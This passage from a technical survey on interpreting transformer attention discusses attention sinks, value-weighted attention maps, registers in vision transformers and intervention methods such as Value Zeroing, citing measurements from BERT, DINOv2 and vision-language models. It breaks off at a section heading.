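Value weighting also makes it possible to say exactly how an ordinary sink differs from a sink logit. Write $a_i$ for the sink's weight at position $i$, and $p_{ij}$ for the weights on the other tokens after rescaling them to sum to 1. Each of those tokens originally has weight $A_{ij} = (1-a_i)p_{ij}$, so the output of an ordinary head is

$$o_i = a_i v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a_i)\sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} p_{ij}v_j$$

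A head with a sink logit computes its output in the same way as a head with an ordinary sink whose value vector is zero ($v_{\text{sink}} = 0$). The attention weights $a_i$ are also set in nearly the same way, except that an ordinary sink's score can depend on the query, while a sink logit is the same for every query. An ordinary sink with a zero value vector can therefore do everything a sink logit can.

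Let $a_i$ be the weight query $i$ gives the sink, and let $p_{ij}$ be its weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Deleting the sink's column from an ordinary attention map, without rescaling the rest, leaves the weights $(1-a_i)p_{ij}$. A map with a sink logit would show the same weights for the same scores. The deletion omits the vector $a_i v_{\text{sink}}$ from the head's output, so the error has length $a_i\|v_{\text{sink}}\|$.

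A short vector can still make this error large. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value norm of 0.05, so it contributes a vector of length 0.045. If the other tokens' value vectors have norms of 1, their combined contribution has a length of at most 0.1, and only if they all point the same way. Ten such tokens with weights of 0.01 and perpendicular value vectors would contribute a vector of length 0.032, which is shorter than the sink's.

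The sink matches the most that the others could add when its length, relative to theirs, reaches $(1-a_i)/a_i$:

| Sink's weight | Relative length at which it matches all the other tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

The more attention a sink receives, the shorter its value vector must be before one can safely ignore it. The sink vectors that Zhang and colleagues measured in diffusion language models are, on average, much too long to meet this standard. At those average lengths, the sink adds more to the head's output than all the other tokens combined could once its weight exceeds about 0.76 in LLaDA or 0.71 in Dream. These figures use value vectors before the output matrix, which could shrink the sink's contribution further, but they are a good reason to measure that contribution before deleting the sink's column. Some sinks have value vectors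 of ordinary length, and deleting their columns would hide most of what the head did.

People already delete sinks informally. Clark and colleagues plotted a head that links prepositions to their objects and left out its attention to the separator "for clarity". The later measurements suggest that this was mostly harmless in BERT, but readers couldn't have known that from the plot alone.

### What an explicit sink leaves uncorrected

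With a sink logit, the ratio of A's attention weight to B's in the worked example is still 7 to 3, although the ratio of their contributions is 7 to 6. Only multiplying the weights by the value norms corrects this, so readers of gpt-oss's attention maps need this step as much as readers of BERT's.

Attention weights can misstate the contributions of ordinary words in a systematic way that the weights alone don't reveal. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. BERT seems to discount common words by shortening their vectors. A map of attention weights, with or without a sink, therefore overstates the contribution of words such as "the".

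Tokens with little attention can also dominate the attention output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) examined two sizes of GPT-2 and found that some tokens with low attention weights had very long value vectors. In the paper's example, a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value norm of 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a token with a weight of 1 and a norm of 1.

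Another experiment changed the model by scaling every value vector to length 1 before the weighted sum. Two GPT-2 models, trained with and without this step, performed almost identically. The scaling seems to make attention weights directly comparable, but it also removes the short value vectors that let a head do nothing. The output matrix could still shrink the sink's vector afterwards, and the weights would then be misleading again. The experiment compared performance and didn't test for sinks.

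Value weighting also works with an output gate, as long as each token's contribution includes the gate, so the two remedies are compatible. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves suggested designing an attention mechanism that could collect almost nothing, since BERT was already using the separator for that purpose. However, value weighting can't test whether an explicit sink makes the model learn more selective weights.

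Visualisation tools have been slower to adopt the correction. In 2021, Bricken and Pehlevan listed Jesse Vig's popular attention visualiser and the Language Interpretability Tool, a program for inspecting language models, among work that showed attention without accounting for value norms. A literature search found no later check of what such tools display by default. Users may need to check whether a tool plots $A_{ij}$ or $A_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, and whether it rescales the rows, because rescaling a value-weighted row to sum to 1 makes an idle head look as active as any other.

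### What a length leaves out

Two long vectors can cancel. Suppose A's and B's vectors in the worked example point in opposite directions and the sink's is perpendicular to both. A and B together leave only 0.01, and the head's whole output has length 0.021. One can measure how far each contribution points along that output by taking its dot product with $o_i$ and dividing by $\|o_i\|^2$:

| Position | Share by length | Share along the head's output |
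|---|---|---|
| Sink | 12% | 76% |
| Token A | 47% | 165% |
| Token B | 41% | −142% |

The shares in the last column add up to 100%, apart from rounding. They show that A and B mostly cancel each other out and that the sink supplies most of what remains, whereas the shares by length suggest that the sink hardly matters.

Vectors can also cancel between heads. Two heads may read the same token and write nearly opposite vectors, so Kobayashi and colleagues add a token's vectors across all heads in a layer before measuring the length of the sum. This describes the layer better but no longer describes any single head.

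Because value vectors can cancel, different attention weights can also produce the same output. A BERT head's value vectors have 64 coordinates, while a passage may have 128 tokens. A small change to a row of weights leaves the output unchanged if it satisfies 64 equations, and one more equation keeps the weights summing to 1. That leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the row without affecting the output. Measuring the lengths of the weighted value vectors doesn't remove this ambiguity. A method called effective attention removes the part of the weights that cancels out, but how well it works depends on the length of the text.

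For many purposes, the most useful direction is one in the model's output. If $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of a particular word, then $A_{ij}f(x_j)\cdot u$ measures how much token $j$ contributes to that score through this head. The contribution can be positive or negative, and it can be summed over tokens and heads. It is zero for a token whose vector is at right angles to $u$, however long the vector is.

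A zero projection onto $u$ rules out only a direct effect on the output. An induction head needs what an earlier head has written to find its target, but the earlier head's output may not directly change the next word's score. Projecting onto $u$ could therefore make an essential head look useless.

All these measures also omit a sink's routing role. Its large weight reduces the contributions of the other tokens. A value-weighted map shows the resulting row of small numbers but does not attribute them to the sink.

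### Following contributions through the model

A head's output is only one part of a layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the residual connection, which adds a token's own vector back in, and to layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the result. If $y$ is the sum of contributions $y_j$, layer normalisation turns each of them into

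$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum's entries, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. Adding these pieces and a fixed bias gives the layer normalisation's output exactly. But $s(y)$ depends on every token, so removing one would change the scale of all the others. The decomposition accounts for the output as it is and does not predict what would happen without a given token.

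They then asked how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They divided the size of that part by the same size plus the size of what comes from the token itself:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Value-weighted attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Plus layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

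Even a value-weighted map therefore greatly overstates how much a layer mixes tokens. Context can still matter despite these low figures. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the vector on the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. Small changes also accumulate. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81% of a token's previous vector and these shares multiplied, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end.

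A method called rollout estimates how much each input token affects each final vector by multiplying together one matrix of token-to-token scores per layer. *GlobEnc* (2022) applies rollout to scores based on vector lengths, which it computes with the second layer normalisation in each BERT layer included. It reports that the two normalisations counteract each other, so including only the first distorts the results.

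Rollout still reduces each contribution to one number, which discards its direction. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input token at every position. It passes these vectors through the attention layers using the model's actual weights, then through the feed-forward networks and the final classifier. This gives each input token a positive or negative score for how far it pushed towards or against a given answer. The method answers two of the objections to using vector lengths, because it lets contributions cancel and accounts for later layers.

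Feed-forward networks are difficult to decompose by token because they are not linear. DecompX replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by its actual input and output. The tokens' contributions add up to the exact output, but each token's share depends on the choice of line. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If two tokens contribute 2 and −3, the input is −1 and the output is zero, so the line is flat and both tokens get a contribution of zero, even though the unit would have output 2 without the second token.

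Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat earlier vector-based and gradient-based methods on standard faithfulness tests. Researchers still use these methods. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which shortens prompts by scoring their tokens, describes both GlobEnc and DecompX. These methods take the attention weights as given, so they trace what moved through a head but don't explain why it attended where it did.

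### Zeroing a value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, which measures how much token $j$ contributes to a layer's output at position $i$. The method sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head of that layer, recomputes the output at position $i$, and takes the cosine distance between the new output and the original. It runs the feed-forward network and both normalisations as usual, so it doesn't have to approximate them.

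Value Zeroing leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. In the worked example, setting the sink's value to zero removes 0.018 from the output and leaves A and B at 0.07 and 0.06. Removing its key as well would make both A and B ten times larger. Value Zeroing can therefore measure what a sink adds without causing the kind of collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw when they dropped the first tokens, but it too ignores the sink's effect on the other weights.

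The paper tested the method on sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural cue word "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have been using the cue words. Raw attention identified them less accurately than random scores did, and value weighting was much better.

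A second test measured faithfulness more directly. The researchers blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell. They then computed the rank correlation between this drop and each method's scores, combined over all layers:

| Method | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
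| Value-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Plus residual connection and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

This is the best direct evidence that value weighting makes an attention map more faithful as well as more readable. The improvement is small, and a correlation of 0.19 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Surprisingly, two more complete measures did worse than the simple one. The paper attributes this to their leaving out the feed-forward network, which can change the vectors considerably. Modarressi and colleagues dispute the comparison because it combines the layers by rollout and uses what they consider a naive measure of success. The order of the more elaborate methods is therefore unsettled, but neither side defends raw attention.

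Value Zeroing scores also need care when compared across texts. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the method to trace which words shape a target word's representation, and rescales the scores to sum to 1 for each context. This keeps the words' ranking but loses the size of their total effect. If zeroing any word's value vector barely changes the target's representation, the rescaled scores can still look the same as in a sentence where one word had a large effect.

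The faithfulness tests in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used BERT and two similar models, which read a whole sentence at once. These tests don't show how much value weighting would help in a left-to-right model such as LLaMA3-8B, where nearly every head has a sink on the first token. The correction could be larger there, because more of the attention goes to a token with a short value vector, but much of that gain might come from suppressing the first token's column, which readers already know to ignore.

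## The case for trusting interventions over cleaned attention maps

The best evidence for value weighting came from blanking out words in BERT's input and measuring how much its answers changed. On the third view, experiments like this one settle which tokens a head used, and even a clean attention map cannot replace them. A map records weights inside the model, but whether a token mattered depends on what the model would have done without it. Finding that out requires changing the computation and comparing the results.

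Deleting the sink's column, adding registers, or training for sparser attention makes the remaining pattern easier to see, but it doesn't show which parts of the input affected the output. The vector at a bright position may hold information from elsewhere in the input, and most of what reaches the output may have come by a route that the map leaves out. Neither problem is visible in the map, and people are likely to trust a clean map more than a cluttered one.

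*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Averaged attention maps could not explain these failures or even show which runs failed. Where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few.

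### The dispute over attention as explanation

This argument is older than the term "attention sink". *Attention is not Explanation* mainly tested LSTMs, older networks that read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the prediction's sensitivity to that word averaged 0.37 on film reviews and was only about 0.1 on a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. When each position's vector came from its own word alone, both figures rose to about 0.65. The likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for one word also depends on the words around it, so the weight on a position doesn't apply to that word alone.

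For each text, the paper also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Because both sets of weights gave the same prediction, it is hard to argue that the original set explains it. One exception was a model that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes, where moving the attention did change positive diagnoses, perhaps because a few words in the notes were decisive.

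Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any model. The search overwrote the weights separately for each text, although the attention layer had learned its weights together with the rest of the network. An average film review has 179 tokens, and the model turns their weighted sum into a single number, which means many sets of weights will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

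They then checked whether the models needed attention at all. With all attention weights set equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. Shuffling the news model's attention weights reveals little about attention in general, because that model barely used it.

A fairer test, in their view, was to train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This was possible on the tasks they tried, though the weights differed less than the hand-made ones. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word separately:

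| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful than the alternative ones, so they contained real information about which words matter. On anaemia, the two sets were equally good. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce alternative weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the result for simple classification may not generalise, although such weights could still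 exist for the other tasks.

Both sides relied on interventions but disagreed about which changes to a model make a fair test, and a sink makes that question harder. Suppose someone shuffles the weights in the worked example and the sink's 0.90 lands on token A. A's contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.90, and the output probably changes a great deal. That would show that the sink was keeping the other weights small, but not whether the map ranks A and B correctly. Swapping only the weights of A and B could test the ranking.

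### Sparse attention and influential words

If a map with many bright cells is hard to interpret, a natural remedy is to train the model to use fewer of them. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether this makes it easier to identify the words that influenced a prediction. They used LSTMs and transformers on three tasks with two possible answers each, and replaced softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero. One of these, sparsemax, chooses the set of weights closest to the raw scores:

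$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \|p - z\|^2$$

where $p$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, softmax gives weights of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A related function has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how sparse the weights are.

Meister and colleagues measured how widely each internal vector depended on the input words, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, which gave a slightly lower average in five of the six comparisons. So even when sparsemax limited attention to a few positions, the vectors at those positions still depended on many input words. Attention weights agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the words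 at the same positions.

On the film reviews, they also found that attention weights agreed less with the importance of the input words as $\lambda$ increased. This is their strongest evidence that sparser maps can be less faithful. They suggest that the model responds to sparse attention by spreading information across positions, but the slight falls under sparsemax barely support that explanation.

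They also report that $\lambda$ and the spread of influence over input words were negatively correlated, by between −0.41 and −0.94, and conclude that sparser attention spreads influence more widely. But they define a larger $\lambda$ as sparser attention, so a negative correlation would mean that influence was more concentrated when attention was sparser. Either the sign or the conclusion seems to be wrong.

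The study also used small models and imperfect measures of importance, and Meister and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which sparsity did make attention more useful for explaining decisions. They also did not measure sinks. Sparsemax weights still sum to 1, so even when a head has nothing useful to contribute, its weights must fall on some token. The study is good evidence against assuming that a sparse map is faithful, but it doesn't show that removing a sink makes a map worse.

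Later work has made attention sparse in already trained models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that this kept the original training loss and concentrated the computation for a task in a few heads and connections, but warns against treating the resulting sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists interpretable attention patterns as the method's benefit and the need for fine-tuning as its drawback. The drawback matters here because fine-tuning changes the model being explained.

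### How registers cleaned up vision transformers

Vision transformers are the clearest case of attention maps becoming more readable but not more faithful. These models cut an image into small squares called patches and treat each as a token. Many have an extra token, called the class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. People often plot the class token's last-layer attention over the patches to see which parts of the image the model used.

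Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated why these maps had bright spots in empty background in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest version of DINOv2, a family of vision models trained without labels, about 2.4% of patch tokens had much longer vectors than the rest. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Their patches looked very similar to neighbouring ones, so the model could discard what they showed without losing much.

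To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various facts from a single token:

| Token | Patch's position | ImageNet class | Type of aircraft | Type of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Patch with a long vector | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Class token | – | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |

The long vectors had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using uninformative patches as storage. They then trained new models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that could store this information instead. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots, but they used four in most experiments.

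The new maps were smoother, and the models performed as well as before or slightly better. A program that finds objects without labels also worked better with registers in two of the three types of model. Its score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The gain in finding objects shows that the patch vectors indicated more accurately where things are in an image, but not that the model used those patches for its summary of the image. The registers that Darcet and colleagues added gave the model a new place to store information about the whole image, and the class token could read it directly from there.

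### Restricting the last layer to patches or registers

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this with an intervention. They took four published DINOv2 models with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and split the output of the class token's last attention layer into two parts:

$$o_{\text{class}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} A_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} A_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

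They set the attention to the registers to zero and computed the output from the patches alone, then did the reverse. Running both versions matters because the output from the patches alone would still resemble the full output if the registers only repeated what the patches already supply.

To compare the outputs, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two sets of vectors make the same images look similar to each other. Let each row of $X$ be the full output for one image and each row of $Y$ the output from patches alone, after subtracting the average from each. Then

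$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the similarity of every pair of images. CKA is 1 if the two matrices are equal up to a scale factor, so shrinking every output vector by the same proportion doesn't change it.

In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly, so the usual reading of the map is reasonable there, at least for the last layer. The match was poor in the two larger models, and in the largest, the registers alone reproduced the full output better than the patches alone did.

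A second test gave similar results. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output, using one example of each of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested it on outputs from patches alone. It did badly in the two larger models. They conclude that the class information doesn't come from the patches. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier trained only on full outputs could also fail if the patch part held the same information in a different form. Together with the CKA results, though, the test makes it hard to argue that the map shows how the large models form their summary.

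Lappe and Giese's most striking example is a single image in the largest model. Its attention map looks much cleaner with registers than without them. Yet the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost exactly at right angles. They note that not all images show such a large mismatch.

If the patch part is $p$ and the register part is $r$, the full output is $p + r$, and its cosine with $p$ has the same sign as $\|p\|^2 + p \cdot r$. The small negative cosine therefore means that $r$ points partly against $p$ and slightly more than cancels it in that direction. So the registers removed the component that the map was supposed to explain, rather than only adding an unrelated vector.

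### Why hiding the register columns misleads

Registers have no position in the image, so the usual heat map leaves them out. Suppose the class token gives 0.80 of its attention to registers, 0.15 to patch A and 0.05 to patch B, and all the value vectors have a length of 1. If the plotting program stretches the heat map's colours to fill the available range, A looks as bright as it would with a weight of 0.75. But A and B together can add a vector no longer than 0.20 to the attention output, while the registers can add one as long as 0.80.

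The map is accurate about how the patches compare within the patch part. The mistake is to treat it as a map of the whole output. In CKA's terms, with $X_p$ and $X_r$ for the two parts across many images,

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

and the visible columns describe only the first term. In a language model, hiding the sink's column can be fairly harmless because the sink often has a very short value vector. Registers can have ordinary-sized ones that carry information about the image, so the same deletion can hide most of what the head did.

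A register can carry information about the image even when its raw vector is nearly identical from image to image. In the largest model, the longest register's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images. A few huge coordinates produced nearly all of that similarity, and layer normalisation shrinks them before the attention layer computes its keys and values. The remaining coordinates can still vary with the image, so comparing the raw vectors would have wrongly suggested that the register was a fixed bias.

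Removing the registers would not be enough to make the map reliable. Lappe and Giese also examined the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. The attention map also omits the residual connection, which carries the class token's vector from the previous layer directly to the output. In the largest model, this earlier vector was much longer than the vector the patches added, and the class token was already close to its final state one layer before the end. In the larger models, the patches alone again matched the final output poorly.

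Lappe and Giese therefore advise building future models without registers, and without a class token that passes through the hidden layers on a residual connection. To stop the model from storing global information in patches instead, they suggest penalising patch tokens that differ too much from their neighbours. Nobody has yet shown that a large model built this way performs as well. They say that showing this would require comparing models of equal complexity.

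Their proposal would also fix only part of the problem. Even if the last layer drew everything from patches, each patch token would already contain information from other parts of the image, just as the internal vectors did in Meister and colleagues' experiments. A bright patch in the last layer would show which vector the class token read, but not which part of the image that vector's information came from.

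### Visual sinks that can be removed without changing the answer

Models that answer questions about images can have sinks in both the text and the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* studied ten such models, using photographs in which the location of the relevant object is known. The paper counts an image token as a sink if it lies outside that object and receives at least 100 times an equal share of attention. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image.

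In these models, an image sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so any query that attends to one tends to attend to the other. At every layer, the paper's intervention set the component of the image sink's key along this direction to the median for image tokens, and left all queries and values unchanged. The token therefore kept its content but no longer attracted unusual attention.

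In four of the seven models, this edit removed the sinks almost completely. The attention they had received returned to the text sink, whose share rose by 0.10 to 0.21, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. But the attention map looked very different. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never in the right object. Afterwards, it was in the right object in 16% to 72% of images, although the object had gained no attention.

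| Model | Sinks' share of attention to the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to the output | Change in next-token probabilities after the edit (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.031 |
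| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.132 |

The last column is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change. The relative length can exceed 1 because the other tokens' contributions can partly cancel those of the sinks.

The paper concludes, with some evidence, that the cleaned map again records where the model looks. When the researchers cropped the region that a map highlighted and showed the model that region again, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned map.

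But this shows only that the cleaned map is good at finding a useful region. It doesn't show that the model's original answer depended on that region. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers spread the sinks' attention over the rest of the image instead of letting it return to the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the right object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. If more attention to the object doesn't improve accuracy, the brightness of that part of the map is a weak guide to how much the answer depends on the object.

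Deleting bright columns from the map, without changing the model, also gave a different result from editing the keys. In the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended token fell in the right object in 20% of images after every image token above the 100-times threshold was deleted, compared with 45% after the edit. Weaker sinks had survived the deletion. Lowering the threshold to 10 times reduced the figure to 10%, because this also deleted parts of the object. Someone with only the attention weights couldn't have known which threshold to choose.

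### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

Interventions can mislead too, as the same study shows. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model with only weak sinks, editing the keys reduced accuracy from 68% to 61%. But the edit also created a new sink in the second layer, with nearly 1,000 times its equal share of attention, so the drop doesn't show that the model needed its original sinks. When the researchers left the first quarter of the layers alone, accuracy was 65%, about the same as the 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

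Xiao and colleagues saw streaming language models collapse when the first tokens were deleted. That result alone could have misled people in the same way, by suggesting that those tokens held vital information, but line breaks worked almost as well in their place. A single deletion can't separate what a token supplies from how its attention weight affects the weights of all the other tokens.

The edit changed predictions more in the Gemma-4 family, but it left the sinks in place. The strongest sink lost only about two percentage points of the attention to the image, so the change in predictions doesn't measure the effect of removing the sinks. There is better evidence that Gemma-4 uses the content of its sinks. Their value vectors are of ordinary length, and subtracting the sinks' contribution greatly changed the direction of the attention layer's output. Its cosine similarity to the original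 was between 0.02 and 0.67, compared with at least 0.98 in the other four models.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the model. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, reports that blocking attention at the sinks made their vectors 80% shorter in DINOv2 but more than four times as long in CLIP, another vision model. Zeroing as many as eight patch sinks in CLIP's middle layers left accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% before. The model seems not to use those sinks, although they would look as bright as any others on an attention map. The post finds DINOv2's sinks in the same four corner patches of every image, which differs from Darcet and colleagues' account, so the two may describe different things.

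A null result can also be hard to interpret. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, and someone testing them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would show that the information they carry does matter. The third view is therefore strongest when researchers choose an intervention for a specific question, check that it did what they intended, and compare it with a control. In the vision-language study, for instance, removing a random direction from the sinks' keys left their attention almost unchanged, which shows that the direction of the text sink's key was what mattered.

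### What a more complete map could show

People who favour value weighting can answer much of this. The map that Lappe and Giese criticise leaves out the registers and ignores the value vectors, but it could include both. A map with a column for each register and one for the residual connection would show when patches supply only a small part of the output. Lappe and Giese used much the same method when they compared the lengths of the patch and residual contributions.

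In the vision-language study, a researcher could have identified the models that relied on their sinks from the lengths of the sinks' contributions alone, which can be calculated from an ordinary run without editing anything. These contributions were short in the four models whose answers barely depended on the sinks and long in the three Gemma-4 models. Lengths are not enough for the image with a cosine of −0.0092, because they don't show that the register part partly cancels the patch part. Measuring each contribution along the direction of the full output would show this, and would give the patches a share close to zero unless their vector was far longer than the output.

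A more complete map still can't show where a register's information came from. If a register supplies 80% of the output, the map shows that the last layer's patches explain little of it, but not which parts of the image the register's information came from. Finding those parts would require tracing contributions back through the earlier layers, or changing parts of the image and observing how the output changes.

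Registers added to a finished model would be a separate case. Darcet and colleagues trained their models with registers from the start, so training could organise the models' computation around them. A register added later might only take over the role of the long-vector patches, which would clean the map but leave the rest of the computation much as it was. The class token could still draw its information from the register, and the visible patches would then explain the output as poorly as before. One could apply Lappe and Giese's test directly by restricting the last layer to the patches, before and after adding the register, and checking whether the cleaner map came any closer to explaining the output.

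## What sinks contribute, and where their work goes when they are removed

A register added to a trained model can only take over a role that another token already had, so its effect depends on that role. The case for an explicit sink is strongest if sinks add nothing to a head's output. A head that uses the sink only to hold unused attention loses nothing when a sink logit or an output gate replaces it. To check this, researchers who weight attention by value vectors would first measure the sink's value vector in each head, while those who rely on interventions would replace that vector and see what changes.

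Most published measurements suggest that sinks add little to the attention output. Su and colleagues list studies that found unusually short value vectors on sinks in BERT, in language models and on background patches in vision transformers. But some sinks in vision transformers have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing those has different effects.

### Two kinds of sink behind one stripe

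In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues distinguish two computations that produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector near zero, so a head that attends to it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

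Their diagnosis combines the length of the sink's value vector, relative to the other tokens', with the rank of the head's update. Let the rows of $O$ be the head's outputs at every position. If every position puts almost all its attention on the sink $s$, then

$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top$$

where $a_s$ is the sink's column of the attention map. Each row is then a multiple of the same vector. The stable rank measures how close a matrix is to this form:

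$$\text{sr}(O) = \frac{\|O\|_F^2}{\|O\|_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if all rows lie along one line, and 2 for two perpendicular rows of equal length. A stable rank near 1 alone doesn't identify a broadcast sink, because a very short vector can also dominate a head's output when almost no attention goes elsewhere.

A broadcast sink does not necessarily make tokens more alike. If two tokens' vectors are a distance of 3 apart and the head adds the same vector to both, they are still 3 apart.

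### How short an empty sink's vector has to be

A head's output can be near zero even if the sink has a long value vector, provided the other tokens' vectors cancel it. Fesser and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose every query in some group gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is never longer than $\delta$. The other tokens share a weight of at most $\epsilon$, so together they add a vector no longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's own contribution then cannot be longer than $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, and dividing by its weight gives

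$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Minimum weight on the sink | Longest possible sink vector |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 1.02 |

If a head gives the sink 99% of its attention and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be close to zero. At 50%, the bound excludes nothing, because no vector in the example is longer than 1. Cancellation is unlikely at that weight, since one fixed sink vector would have to cancel a different mixture of the other tokens' vectors for each query. But the bound does not rule it out, and the paper's counts in trained models include sinks with weights as low as 50%.

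### Two tasks with known answers

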